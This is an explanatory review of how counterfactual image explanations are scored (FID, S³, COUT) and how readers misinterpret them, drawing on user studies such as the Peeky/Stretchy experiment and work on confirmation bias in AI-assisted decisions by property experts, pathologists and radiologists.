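Researchers compare methods mainly by automatic scores. Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, measures realism. A standard image network called Inception turns each picture into a list of features, and FID compares the real pictures (r) with the generated ones (g) through the mean μ and covariance Σ of those features:

FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½)

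A lower FID is better. Edited pictures share most of their pixels with the originals, which makes the score look better than it should. Researchers therefore often use a version called sFID, which splits the images into groups and compares the edits with the originals of other pictures. Neither version uses the classifier being explained, so an edit that realistically changes a jay's head, the branch and the caption can score about as well as one that changes only the head, although the reader can conclude much less from it.

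SimSiam similarity (S³) measures how close a counterfactual is to the original image. The SimSiam network encodes both images, and S³ is the cosine of the angle between their encodings, so 1 means they point the same way. A high S³ means that little changed overall, but you can't tell from it how many properties changed or which of them mattered.

A method can even achieve a high flip rate without visibly changing the image. In *Cycle-Consistent Counterfactuals by Latent Transformations*, Khorram and Li (2022) tested an ordinary adversarial attack alongside several explanation methods, and the attack flipped 99.8% of decisions about handwritten digits and all decisions about clothing. They warn that relying on the flip rate alone can mislead.

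They also introduced Counterfactual Transition, or COUT, which rewards edits that flip the decision with few changed pixels. The program ranks the pixels by how much the edit changed them, then copies them into the original in T batches, starting with the largest changes. After each batch, it records the classifier's score for the original class and for the target class. For each class k, it computes the area under the resulting curve:

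AUPC_k = (1/T) Σ ½ [f_k(x⁽ᵗ⁾) + f_k(x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾)], summed from t = 0 to T − 1

COUT = AUPC_target − AUPC_original

COUT lies between −1 and 1. Suppose that over four batches the probability of "bulbul" goes 0, 0.9, 1, 1, 1 and that of "jay" goes 1, 0.1, 0, 0, 0. The areas are 0.85 and 0.15, so COUT is 0.70. If "bulbul" instead rises gradually through 0, 0.2, 0.6, 0.9 and 1, and "jay" falls to match, COUT is only 0.10.

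The formula for the area in Sobieski and colleagues' paper has a minus sign between the two scores, which must be a misprint. With a minus sign, the scores of all the pictures between the first and last cancel out, and COUT could never exceed 1/T, far below the values they report.

COUT comes closer than the other scores to testing what the decision depends on, because it runs the classifier on partly edited pictures. But it adds the edited pixels in order of how much they changed, regardless of what they depict. It would add a caption that turns from white to black before feathers that turn from blue to brown, even if the classifier ignored captions. If the first batch contains parts of both the feathers and the head, a high score can't separate their effects. COUT also doesn't reliably penalise adversarial edits. In Khorram and Li's test on digits, the attack scored 0.471, while two methods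 designed to explain decisions scored −0.253 and −0.557. The attack was detectable from its FID, which was 203, compared with about 50 for each of those two methods.

Good scores can even make a counterfactual harder to understand, since an edit that is hard to see usually looks realistic and stays close to the original. Spanos and colleagues list results for ACE on driving scenes, where one version flipped 99.9% of decisions with an FID of 1.02 and an S³ of 0.997. They say methods of this kind often make subtle edits, and users may struggle to see why the class changed.

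### Do the scores match people's judgements?

*Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026) compared seven automatic scores with human ratings. The researchers generated counterfactuals for classifiers of mushrooms, obesity levels and heart disease, and selected 85. They recruited 167 participants through the site Prolific to rate these on perceived accuracy, understandability, plausibility, sufficiency of detail and satisfaction. Each counterfactual received about 24 sets of ratings, which they averaged into one overall score.

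The trust score was the only automatic score that correlated significantly with this average across all 85. It compares how close the changed input lies to training examples of its new class and to those of the nearest other class. Its correlation was 0.307, so it accounts for about 9% of the variation in ratings. The other six scores, including proximity and the number of changed features, had correlations between -0.1 and 0.1. Combining scores didn't help much. The researchers tried all 127 combinations with five kinds of predictive model, and even the best kind did worse on average than always predicting the mean rating.

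The results varied between datasets. For mushrooms, several scores had correlations between −0.38 and −0.64 with some of the ratings, which Liedeker and colleagues interpret as a preference for fewer and smaller changes. But participants answered on a scale from 1 for "definitely yes" to 4 for "definitely no", and the paper doesn't mention reversing the scale. If it wasn't reversed, the negative correlations would mean that people preferred more changes. The sizes of the correlations are easier to trust than their directions, but each dataset had only 25 to 30 counterfactuals, so the study could reliably detect only large effects within a dataset.

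In a pilot study by Choudhury and colleagues, 20 online workers chose between sets of changes instead of rating them. Each worker saw 20 rejected loan applications, with two possible sets of changes for each, and picked the more acceptable set. They picked the set with better proximity in 63.81% of cases and the set with fewer changed features in about 69%, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers had selected pairs that ranked differently under ordinary proximity and under a version weighted by their own estimates of how hard each feature is to change, so the figures may not hold for pairs in general.

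The participants' reasons were mostly practical. One would rather move from a private to a government job than ask for a smaller loan. After a second study with 41 people, Choudhury and colleagues built a model that uses each person's view of which changes are difficult and how much change is too much. It predicted preferences with 84.37% accuracy. This is useful for advising loan applicants but has little bearing on the jay, because nobody has to carry out the changes that would turn it into a bulbul.

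Both studies used tables of named features, so they don't test FID, S³ or COUT. Neither measured whether participants understood correctly. Participants reported how satisfying an explanation was or which option they preferred, but didn't have to say which change had altered the decision or what the classifier would do with another input. People who are more satisfied with an explanation won't necessarily answer such questions better. Liedeker and colleagues cite earlier work in which counterfactuals improved comprehension without increasing trust or satisfaction, and other work in which the reverse happened.

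## Do readers mistake incidental changes for causes?

In the most thorough experiment on this question, about one reader in five mistook an incidental change for something the classifier relied on. To count such mistakes, researchers must know what the classifier relies on, and nobody knows this exactly for photographs of birds. Readers can also draw on their own knowledge when the subject is familiar. Schuessler, Weiß and Sixt (2021), in *Two4Two*, mention a study in which some participants began reasoning about specific horse-riding equipment, apparently because they knew more about the subject than others. The three researchers therefore wrote a program that draws two invented animals.

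### Peeky and Stretchy

*Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment with two kinds of animal made of blocks, Peeky and Stretchy. Each has four blocks for the spine and four for the legs. One pair of legs always sticks out. The other pair sits further in on a Peeky and further out on a Stretchy. Its position runs from 0 to 1, with Peekies at 0.52 or below and Stretchies at 0.48 or above. Between 0.48 and 0.52 the two animals are equally common, so a classifier must use features other than the legs to do better than chance there.

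The researchers planted two clues to the class besides the legs. The first was the animals' colour, which varied from red to blue. In the range where the legs were ambiguous, Stretchies were more often red and Peekies more often blue, so colour helped to tell them apart where the legs did not. Away from that range the colours gradually became evenly mixed, which made the pattern hard to spot. The second clue was the shape of the blocks. Clear Peekies had mostly cubic blocks and clear Stretchies had mostly round ones, but in the ambiguous range shape was unrelated to the class, so it added no information beyond what the legs gave. Background colour and the animal's posture (how it bends and turns) were unrelated to the class throughout.

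### A classifier that draws its own counterfactuals

The classifier was an invertible neural network. It turns an image into a list of numbers z, from which it can rebuild the image exactly by running backwards. The class score is a weighted sum of those numbers,

f(x) = w · z + b

where w is a list of weights and b is a constant. To raise the score, the program adds a multiple of the weights to the list, giving z + αw, and runs the network backwards to get a new image. The score rises by α(w · w). If there were only two numbers, with weights 3 and 4, then w · w would be 25. Moving the score from −2 to 2 would take α = 0.16, which adds 0.48 to the first number and 0.64 to the second.

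This method needs no separate generative model, so no second network can add its own associations, such as the beards that may have come with old age in ACE's edits. But it doesn't confine the edit to one property. Every number with a non-zero weight changes, and the rebuilt image can differ from the original in any respect.

The network may not use a planted clue, so Sixt and colleagues also measured whether it did. They changed one attribute at a time and recorded how often the decision flipped. They also calculated R², the share of the variation in the score explained by a straight-line relationship with the attribute. A high R² means that changing the attribute shifts the score in a consistent direction. Finally, they trained another network to estimate the attributes from an image, and used it to measure how much each attribute changed along a series of counterfactuals.

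| Attribute | Decisions flipped by changing it alone | R² | Average shift in the counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | 41.7% | 0.933 | 0.662 |
| Animal colour | 7.1% | 0.751 | 0.440 |
| Block shape | 3.9% | 0.307 | 0.624 |
| Bending | 3.6% | 0.000 | 0.059 |
| Background colour | 2.6% | 0.006 | 0.045 |

Sixt and colleagues counted legs, colour and shape as relevant, and background and posture as irrelevant. This is reasonable, but it depends on using R², since shape and bending hardly differ when judged by flips alone. Changing the background flipped about one decision in 38, but it pushed the score towards Peeky about as often as towards Stretchy. A participant who called the background relevant was therefore wrong about the classifier's general pattern, although the background does decide the answer for some images.

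### The experiment

Participants saw one of three explanations of the same classifier. The first and simplest was a grid of 50 ordinary images in five columns, from "very certain" Peekies through "unsure" to "very certain" Stretchies. The second, counterfactuals, had a similar layout, but each row showed a single animal changing step by step from one class towards the other. The third used concepts, which are recurring patterns in the network's internal activity that a program finds automatically. For each of the five concepts that correlated best with the score, participants saw example images with the corresponding regions highlighted.

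Sixt and colleagues first tried the grid alone on 50 people and kept the answers of 43. Of these, 86% recognised that the legs mattered but only 49% found the colour bias, so a better explanation could help more people find it.

For the main study, the researchers recruited 240 people with academic degrees through Prolific and randomly assigned 80 to each type of explanation. Participants watched three tutorial videos and had to pass comprehension tests. They then judged whether each of the five attributes was relevant to the system, gave a written reason, and earned 40 pence for every correct answer. Random answers would be right half the time. Before collecting data, the researchers had publicly registered their predictions that participants would do better with counterfactuals than with the grid, and worse with concepts.

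Two annotators then read the written reasons and excluded people who had pasted the same answer repeatedly or had badly misunderstood the task, which left 192 participants.

| Correct answers | Counterfactuals (62 people) | Image grid (71) | Concepts (59) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 84.5% | 80.8% | 32.2% |
| Leg position | 100.0% | 85.9% | 45.8% |
| Animal colour | 82.3% | 59.2% | 32.2% |
| Background | 79.0% | 95.8% | 18.6% |
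| Block shape | 90.3% | 93.0% | 32.2% |
| Posture | 71.0% | 70.4% | 32.2% |

The first prediction failed because the overall difference between counterfactuals and the grid was not statistically significant (P = 0.441). The exclusions may even have made the counterfactuals look better than they were, because the annotators removed 18 people from that group and only nine from the grid group. If the people who understood an explanation least were the most likely to be removed, the exclusions would have helped the counterfactual group more.

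The results strongly supported the second prediction. People who saw concepts did worse than chance on every attribute, and about four in five called the background relevant. Many had expected the program to highlight a relevant feature completely and consistently. But colour, shape and posture all occupy the same part of the picture, so highlighting the animal can't show which of them matters.

Counterfactuals and the grid had similar overall scores, but their results differed by attribute. Counterfactuals made people better at recognising the legs (P < 0.001) and the colour (P = 0.033), but worse at dismissing the background (P = 0.033). Sixt and colleagues had not pre-registered these comparisons by attribute. They corrected the P-values for eight tests, but 0.033 is not far below the usual threshold of 0.05, so the colour and background results deserve some caution.

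### Why some people blamed the background

On the background question, 13 of the 62 people who saw counterfactuals answered wrongly, compared with three of the 71 who saw the grid. The written reasons suggest that the extra errors came from people who noticed the background change and took it to be relevant. Of the people who saw counterfactuals, 21 noticed a change, and 12 of them concluded that the background was relevant, including one who wrote that the change was "a little subtle but it does" happen in every case. The other nine thought it too slight to matter. Another 29 wrote that the background didn't change, and so considered it irrelevant.

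The twelve read too much into the row, because the background had changed along with the legs, colour and shape, and the row gave no way to separate its effect from theirs. The nine were right about the background, but their reasoning was also flawed, because the size of a change is poor evidence of its importance. Adversarial examples show that a small change can have a large effect on a classifier.

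Judging by size worked fairly well here because the three relevant attributes happened to shift the most. It would have failed if participants had been asked to rank the attributes. Block shape shifted more than colour (0.624 against 0.440), so they would have put shape above colour, although colour had nearly twice as many flips and a much higher R². Participants only had to sort attributes into relevant and irrelevant, so this mistake couldn't appear in their answers, and the perfect score for legs doesn't show that they were reasoning soundly.

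The table may overstate how much worse counterfactuals are than ordinary images on this point, because the people who saw the grid in the main study were unusually good at dismissing the background. In the preliminary study, 86% rejected the background after seeing the same kind of grid. In the 30-person experiment that Schuessler and colleagues reported in 2021, 83% did so after seeing a larger grid. Combining the two grid groups of 2022 gives nine wrong answers from 114 people, or 8%, which is still lower than the 21% for counterfactuals. The twelve written reasons are separate evidence that the shifting background caused this gap.

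A background shift of 0.045 is also a very slight incidental change, and only a third of the people who saw it mentioned it. Anyone who carefully compares the two photographs of the jay will see that the branch is different. If about half of those who notice a change call it relevant, as in this study, edits like the jay's should mislead many more people. But people might dismiss a branch or a caption as obviously irrelevant, which they couldn't do with the background of an invented animal.

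Researchers have since planted known spurious features in more realistic pictures. Bender and colleagues added an artificial copyright tag to the corner of portraits so that it correlated with smiling. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) uses six datasets of this kind. In one, sex predicts whether a person's hair is labelled blond in 98% of the training portraits, and in another, the hospital that supplied a tissue image always predicts whether the label is "tumour". Both papers use these datasets to score methods automatically. The same pictures would suit an experiment with people, since the researchers know what the right answer should be. So far, the evidence that a stray change in a counterfactual image misleads readers seems to come mainly from Peeky and Stretchy.

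### People who expected every image to fit

Sixt and colleagues also found that, with each of the three explanations, some participants wrongly assumed in their written reasons that a relevant attribute must fit every image. One who saw the grid noticed both blue Stretchies and blue Peekies, and argued that "If the color was relevant peeky/stretchy would be in one color". Most who reasoned this way missed the colour bias. Others thought in terms of tendencies. One wrote that "Peeky is more likely to be blue in colour", added that this was not always true, and concluded that colour might be somewhat relevant.

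The first participant looked for a case that broke the rule and dropped the rule on finding one, which most of Wason's students failed to do. That approach suits a rule about increasing numbers, which has no exceptions, but it fails with a classifier that adds up several clues, because a strong clue from the legs can outweigh the colour.

This may be why counterfactuals helped with colour. In the grid, neighbouring animals differ in every attribute at once, and many have the "wrong" colour. In a row of counterfactuals, the animal stays recognisably the same while its colour changes in one direction. The colour changes similarly in the next row, so people who demand consistency find it. But a background that shifts slightly in each row can look just as consistent.

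None of these errors is evidence of confirmation bias. The participants had first seen the animals only minutes earlier and had no particular reason to expect the background to matter. Sixt and colleagues used invented animals to keep prior beliefs out of the results. All that everyone knew in advance, from the tutorial, was that the legs distinguish a Peeky from a Stretchy. The classifier did use the legs, so people who trusted the tutorial without checking gave the same answer as people who checked.

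### A test with shoes

Results differ when people already know the subject. In *Relevant Irrelevance*, Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2024) trained a network to distinguish ankle boots from sneakers in small grey images. They showed 131 people the network's inputs with counterfactuals, with "alterfactuals", with both, or with no explanation. An alterfactual is nearly the reverse of a counterfactual. It changes an image as much as possible without changing the network's decision or the image's distance from the point where the decision would flip, so it shows directly what the network ignores.

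After eight examples, participants rated how relevant four features were. The presence of a boot shaft and of a raised heel affected the classifier's decisions, while the shaft's width and the shoe's colour and pattern did not. The four groups did not differ significantly in how well they distinguished the relevant features from the irrelevant ones (p = 0.455). Participants who had seen no explanation already identified the relevant features very well, and Mertes and colleagues suggest that they drew on their knowledge of shoes.

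That makes the result hard to use. If most people can guess the answer from general knowledge, a counterfactual has little chance to mislead or help them. The right answers were also less certain than for Peeky and Stretchy, because the researchers had chosen the four features from their own experience with the classifier and from LIME and SHAP scores. With about 33 people per group, the researchers could also easily have missed a modest difference.

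The explanations did affect how well people predicted the classifier's decisions. People who saw alterfactuals, alone or with counterfactuals, did better than those who saw counterfactuals alone. In the group's earlier study, *Alterfactual Explanations* (2022), the classifier was a fixed rule that the researchers had written, applied to numerical features in a made-up problem. There, alterfactuals improved people's understanding of which features mattered but had little effect on their predictions. The two studies' results conflict on what alterfactuals improve, but it makes sense that alterfactuals helped more with judging relevance in the earlier study, where participants couldn't rely on what they already knew.

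### Conclusions that an explanation doesn't support

People also read too much into written counterfactuals that contain no incidental changes. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues tested 200 people in the UK, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. Participants read explanations of programs that predicted a person's risk of chronic disease from seven measurements, such as glucose, insulin and body mass index (BMI). The programs were simple enough for the researchers to know that every explanation was accurate.

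Each participant saw four kinds of explanation:

- a bar chart of how much the program relied on each measurement overall
- a map of how the prediction changed with two of the measurements
- the program itself, as an equation or a decision tree
- a counterfactual, for instance that the program would have predicted a low risk for someone if their glucose had been 150 and their BMI 30

For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The first was about the explanation's content, and the second went beyond it. For the counterfactual, the second statement was that BMI and glucose were the most influential of the seven factors in this person's result. The correct answer was "cannot infer", because the counterfactual shows only that changing both would be enough to change the result.

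Only 39% answered correctly, compared with the 33% expected from guessing among three options. This was still the best result for any of the four explanations. The map and the bar chart were the easiest to understand, with 85% and 68% correct on the information they showed, but people were also more likely to draw unsupported conclusions from them.

When asked about the content of the counterfactual itself, 53% of participants answered correctly. Some had to judge whether lowering BMI to 30 and changing nothing else would have brought the result down to low risk, which Xuan and colleagues marked false. Participants who said it was true credited one change with an effect that required both, which is the same mistake as saying that the feathers alone turned the jay into a bulbul.

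The marking is a little harsh, though. The statement is definitely false only if the counterfactual is the smallest change that works. Otherwise, lowering BMI alone might have been enough. The same assumption is needed to judge the alternative version, which said that a glucose level of 160 and a BMI of 35 would have left the result unchanged. A careful participant who didn't make this assumption could reasonably have answered "cannot infer" and lost the mark, so the 53% may understate how many people understood the explanation. The 39% doesn't have this problem, because no assumption about smallest changes would make BMI and glucose the most influential factors.

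Xuan and colleagues suggest that confirmation bias led people to assume that the features in an explanation must be the most important ones. They did not test this, and a simpler account would also explain the result: people may just assume that an explanation mentions what matters most. The two accounts are hard to tell apart here because many people have heard that blood sugar and weight affect health, so they may have believed that glucose and BMI were important before they read anything. An experiment that used obscure measurements for half the participants could have separated the two accounts.

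*Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) found a related mistake in interviews with nine people. The participants saw three explanations of a network that scored applications for a higher credit card limit, including a counterfactual and a set of curves that plot how an applicant's score would change as a single feature varies. They used characteristics of the curves to judge how important the features were, although such curves are not designed to show this. Nine people are too few to estimate how common these misreadings are, but the interviews show how they happen. When participants wanted information that an explanation didn't contain, they often made up a plausible assumption about how the explanation worked and reasoned from it, without realizing they were doing so.

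*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) describes two more assumptions, similar to those that Barocas and colleagues list. Loan applicants will assume that exceeding the stated income is as good as reaching it, and that the advice will hold if their other details change in the meantime. The paper argues this from an example and doesn't measure how many applicants make these assumptions.

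### How people make counterfactuals themselves

People may read too much into machine-made edits partly because they would make such edits differently. In *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*, Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2022) gave 42 computer science students a simple drawing tool and 50 handwritten digits that a network had got wrong. They asked the students to edit each image to help the program label it correctly, for example when it had labelled a 5 as a 3. Half the students also had to make the smallest changes possible. Another five students edited 30 doodles of things such as helicopters and pizzas. The researchers then ran four computer methods on the same images, including the one by Wachter and colleagues.

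The students changed the digits more than three of the four methods did. The fourth, Revise, uses a generative model, and its edits were about as large as the students' or larger, depending on the measure. Students told to change as little as possible made smaller edits than the other students, but still larger ones than those three methods did.

The students also made different kinds of edits from the computer methods. When the network misclassified a helicopter as a mushroom, the students added rotor blades, while the computer methods altered a few pixels in ways that people can barely see. For digits, the network's average confidence in the new class was 0.94 for the students' edits and between 0.33 and 0.66 for the four methods. Delaney and colleagues conclude that people aim for a typical member of the new class rather than the nearest image that the network would classify differently.

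The researchers averaged all the students' edits of an image before comparing them with the computer's. This can't have exaggerated the size of the edits, because the average of several edited images is never further from the original than the images' average distance from it. But it may have made the results look more typical, since averaging reduces the effect of any one student's unusual edits.

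The students also had a different task from the computer methods, which looked for any change that would alter the network's output. The students couldn't run the network, so they drew what makes a 5 a 5 or a helicopter a helicopter. A reader who expects a counterfactual to be like the students' drawings will assume that every visible change is there for a reason, as each rotor blade was. Such a reader could sensibly call a shifted background relevant. Delaney and colleagues didn't ask anyone to interpret a finished counterfactual, so their study makes this explanation plausible but doesn't test it.

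## Do readers favour the cause they already believed in?

Nobody seems to have tested this directly with counterfactual explanations. Several experiments have found that people give more weight to explanations or advice that they agree with, but these experiments used other kinds of explanation, and most of their results have at least one innocent interpretation. A direct test would have to meet three conditions:

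- The researchers know what each participant believed beforehand, either because they asked or because they planted the belief themselves.
- The counterfactuals fit several causes equally well, so that the pictures give nobody a reason to prefer one of them.
- The researchers know what the classifier really relies on. Otherwise they can't tell a biased reader from a well-informed one.

No published study appears to meet all three. The experiment with Peeky and Stretchy came close, but its participants had hardly any beliefs about invented animals. A follow-up could give participants beliefs by telling half of them that classifiers of this kind usually rely on colour, and the other half that they usually rely on block shape. Before and after seeing the same edits, in which colour and shape change together and equally noticeably, everyone would estimate how likely each cause was. The groups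 would show confirmation bias if their estimates ended up further apart than they began, but not if each group simply kept its opinion.

### When is it sound to rely on a prior belief?

Keeping an opinion after seeing an ambiguous picture is rational under probability theory. By Bayes' theorem, the odds on a hypothesis after new evidence are the earlier odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. This ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the alternative is true.

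Suppose tests of ten similar bird classifiers show that eight rely on feathers and two on the head. A reader who knows this should be 80% confident that a new classifier relies on feathers. She then sees the edited jay. Its feathers and head have both changed, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and her confidence should stay at 80%. If asked which change mattered, she can reasonably answer that it was probably the feathers. She will be wrong about one such classifier in five, but she isn't biased, because she bases her answer on the earlier tests and doesn't count the picture as further support.

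She would be biased if the picture, or ten more like it, raised her confidence to 90%. She would also be biased if she ignored a picture that does distinguish between the two causes. Suppose changing only the head flips the decision 90% of the time if the classifier relies on the head, and 10% of the time if it relies on feathers. A flip is then nine times as likely if the classifier relies on the head, so seeing one should change her odds for feathers from 4:1 to 4:9 and lower her belief in feathers from 80% to 31%.

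A reader's final answer doesn't show whether he was biased. One reader may have been 80% sure all along that the classifier relied on feathers, while another was 60% sure and let an ambiguous picture persuade him. Both would name feathers as the cause. A reader can also handle new evidence perfectly but start from a poorly founded belief. For example, he might expect feathers to matter because field guides describe them, but field guides explain how people identify jays, which may have little to do with how a classifier does it.

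### Property experts who had stated their beliefs

*Expl(AI)ned* (Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz, 2023) is the closest study to a direct test. It measured beliefs before and after a pricing task, but used SHAP values instead of counterfactual explanations. It recruited 153 experts from the German property industry to estimate asking prices per square metre for flats that differed only in city (Frankfurt or Cologne), whether they had a balcony, and how many people in the district voted Green. Each expert first used sliders to state how many euros each attribute added or subtracted, and rated their confidence. They then priced eight more flats. One group worked alone, another saw a program's price predictions, and a third also saw SHAP values, which gave each attribute's contribution to the prediction in euros. Finally, everyone set the sliders again.

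Experts who had seen SHAP values changed their stated contributions by an average of €299, compared with about €165 in each of the other groups. Bauer and colleagues counted an explanation as confirming if it had the same sign as the expert's belief, for example if both had balconies raising the price. They then estimated a weight for how strongly the experts' final beliefs followed the explanations, where 0 means the explanation had no influence and 1 means the final belief moved with it euro for euro.

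| Confidence in the prior belief | Weight on a conflicting explanation | Weight on a confirming explanation |
|---|---|---|
| All experts' beliefs | 0.303 | 0.469 |
| Low confidence | 0.344 | 0.451 |
| High confidence | 0.145 | 0.446 |

Overall, the experts gave confirming explanations about 50% more weight than conflicting ones. For confident beliefs, they gave them three times as much weight, while for less confident beliefs the difference was not statistically significant. When a belief was confident, a SHAP value of €500 went with a shift of about €73 if it contradicted the belief and about €223 if it supported it.

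Bauer and colleagues conclude that the experts showed confirmation bias, because a person following Bayes' theorem would give an explanation the same weight whether or not it agreed with their existing belief. But equal weighting follows only if the experts knew how far to trust the program. Suppose an expert is 90% sure that balconies raise prices and 80% sure that the program is reliable, meaning that it always gets the direction of an effect right. If it is unreliable, it is right half the time. When an explanation then shows balconies lowering prices, Bayes' theorem cuts the chance that the program is reliable to 44%. For an expert who was only 60% sure about balconies, the chance falls only to 76%.

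A confident expert therefore has good reason to discount an explanation that contradicts him, while an unsure one has much less. The table roughly fits this pattern. Experts gave confirming explanations almost the same weight at every level of confidence, but gave conflicting ones little weight when they were confident. The weights alone can't show whether that confidence was justified, so the experts may still have been biased.

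Comparing signs is also a crude way to measure agreement. An expert who valued a balcony at €50 and saw a SHAP value of €1,000 counts as confirmed, while one who valued it at −€50 and saw €50 counts as contradicted. The study is also limited because Bauer and colleagues asked about prices, not about what the program relied on. SHAP values give each attribute's contribution directly, so the experts never faced the ambiguity of the edited jay.

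In their other study, 607 laypeople decided whether to invest money with borrowers who might not repay it, based on ten personal traits of each borrower. At first they relied most on how agreeable the borrower was. Some participants then saw predictions with LIME explanations, which showed that competitiveness and patience affected the predictions but agreeableness hardly did. These participants relied less on agreeableness while the explanations were on the screen, but went back to it afterwards. They also gave more weight to competitiveness and patience, which they had already thought relevant, and this change lasted. In the final round, they made the more profitable decision 56.5% of the time, compared with 62.7% for people who had seen only predictions.

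Bauer and colleagues also compare this to confirmation bias. However, here they inferred beliefs from investment decisions and showed the explanations as coloured bars. People may notice and remember a long bar for competitiveness better than a very short one for agreeableness, so participants without prior beliefs might have learned just as unevenly.

*Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* (2022) contains the related hypothesis that a counsellor predicting somebody's risk will become more confident if the features SHAP ranks highest overlap with the causes she already had in mind. Her added confidence could be bias, but it could also be a proper response to finding that a program trained on a lot of data picked out the same features.

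### Doctors and a second opinion

The medical studies have the same ambiguity. *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making* (Bashkirova and Krpan, 2024) found that psychologists trusted an AI's triage recommendations more, and were more willing to accept them, when the recommendations matched their own judgement. If the psychologists were good at triage, their agreement with a recommendation was a fair sign that it was sound.

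Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024), in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, tried to isolate the harmful cases of confirmation bias. They asked 28 pathology experts, more than half of them with over 15 years of experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. At least two weeks later, the experts estimated the same images again, this time with an AI's estimate to help them. The AI's explanation consisted of two prototypes, the tumour cell and the normal cell it had classified most confidently, and coloured dots marking every cell it had counted.

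For their main comparison, Rosbach and colleagues kept only cases in which the expert's first and final estimates were both more than five percentage points from the truth. When the AI's figure was within 15 points of the first estimate, it had a weight of 0.60 in the final estimate, and the first estimate had a weight of 0.25. When the AI's figure was further away, the weights were 0.43 and 0.47. The experts were also more confident when the AI's figure roughly matched their own (3.87 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.24 when it didn't). Rosbach and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias. They argue that if the experts had merely been committed to their first answers, the weights would have been the same in both groups of cases.

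The two groups of cases are not really comparable, though. Among the close cases, Rosbach and colleagues kept only those in which the AI was also more than five points wrong and all three figures erred in the same direction, but they did not filter the distant cases this way. Selecting cases partly by the expert's final answer can produce different weights even if experts treat all advice alike. The split between 0.60 and 0.25 is also uncertain because, when two figures never differ by more than 15 points, it is hard to tell which one the final estimate followed.

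The higher confidence is reasonable, because two competent observers who independently reach similar figures are both more likely to be right. The researchers had picked cases in which both the expert and the AI were wrong, but the experts had no way of knowing that. The experts also never saw the AI's figure without its explanation, so any bias may have come from the figure alone.

Rosbach and colleagues describe two earlier experiments. In one, by Rosenbacke, almost no physician revised a wrong judgement about recurring ear infections after an AI had confirmed it. This is weak evidence of bias, because confirmation gives nobody a reason to revise. In the other, by Wysocki and colleagues, clinicians deciding whether to admit COVID-19 patients used explanations to justify their first decisions, and kept their beliefs when the explanations contradicted them. This is better evidence, because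 contradiction does give a reason to reconsider, although the clinicians may have had good reasons to distrust a particular explanation.

### Radiologists and counterfactual animations

One study did show visual counterfactuals to experts. Cohen, Brooks and colleagues (2021), in *Gifsplanation via Latent Shift*, made them with an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress an image into a shorter list of numbers z and rebuild it from that list. If D is the network that rebuilds images and f is the classifier's score for a disease, the program computes

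z_λ = z + λ · ∂f(D(z))/∂z

and rebuilds an image from z_λ. A negative λ lowers the score and a positive λ raises it. A series of values gives the frames of a short animation, in which the signs of disease shrink or grow.

As with Peeky and Stretchy, the edit can change several properties at once. The animation can also miss features that affect the score. Passing images of diseased patients through the autoencoder without any edit lowered the classifiers' scores by 0.12 on average. Cohen and colleagues think the autoencoder removes some of the features behind high scores, and an animation can't show a change in a feature that has been removed.

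Two radiologists, with two and 12 years of experience, rated 240 positive predictions covering six conditions, half of them wrong. They saw each prediction twice, once with three conventional heatmaps and once with the animation and a heatmap made from it, and rated their confidence in the prediction from 1 to 5 each time. A good explanation should raise confidence in correct predictions and lower it in wrong ones. With the animations, confidence rose by 0.15 points for correct predictions (p = 0.01) and by 0.04 for wrong ones, though the second rise may well be chance (p = 0.57). Cohen and colleagues had expected wrong predictions to score lower and say the result raises concerns about overconfidence, though some of the labels may have been wrong.

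The results were better for some conditions. *The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays* (2023), a shorter account of the experiment, reports that for lung masses, confidence rose by 0.25 for correct predictions and fell by 0.15 for wrong ones. The classifier sometimes mistook a port, a small implanted medical device, for a mass. In the animation the port shrank, so a radiologist could see at once that the classifier had not found a tumour. A change in an object that an expert can name and rule out is much easier to read than a dispersed edit.

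The radiologists' comments don't make clear whether they favoured causes they already believed in. One wrote that, for most conditions, the animations made them more confident that the classifier was looking at what a radiologist would look at. They may have been right, but they may also have noticed the part of a spread-out change that they expected to see, especially as the questionnaire asked whether the model was looking at "the correct feature". The other radiologist was sure that the classifier sometimes predicted a pneumothorax (air around the lung) just because the patient had a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat the condition. This sounds like an unexpected discovery, unless the radiologist had already suspected chest tubes. Recording both radiologists' expectations beforehand and then editing out only the tube would have helped to settle both questions.

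### Other reasons for the same mistake

Suppose a reader wrongly concludes that the jay's feathers made the classifier change its label to "bulbul". Confirmation bias could explain this mistake, but so could several other causes. An experimenter can tell these causes apart by finding out what would change the reader's mind.

| Reason for blaming the feathers | What should change the answer |
|---|---|
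| The feathers changed most visibly | Making the new feathers less conspicuous |
| The reader trusts whatever the system seems to suggest | Evidence that the system is often wrong |
| The first edit the reader saw pointed to feathers | Showing the edits in a different order |
| The reader has good evidence about similar classifiers | An edit that changes only the head and flips the decision |
| Confirmation bias | Giving the reader a different belief at the start |

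These reasons can also combine. For instance, a prior belief can lead someone to look at the feathers and make that change the most visible one to them.

Visibility alone can certainly mislead people, as the shifting background did in the experiment with Peeky and Stretchy.

Excessive trust in the system is harder to separate from confirmation bias, partly because researchers use the same name for both. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) compared four explanation methods in 19 studies with 50 people each. Two produce heatmaps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced the classifier's prediction, and two produce prototypes, which match parts of the image to similar patches from training photographs. In one task, participants saw a prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right. They accepted 66% to 76% of the correct predictions, depending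 on the method and the set of images, but also 54% to 67% of the wrong ones.

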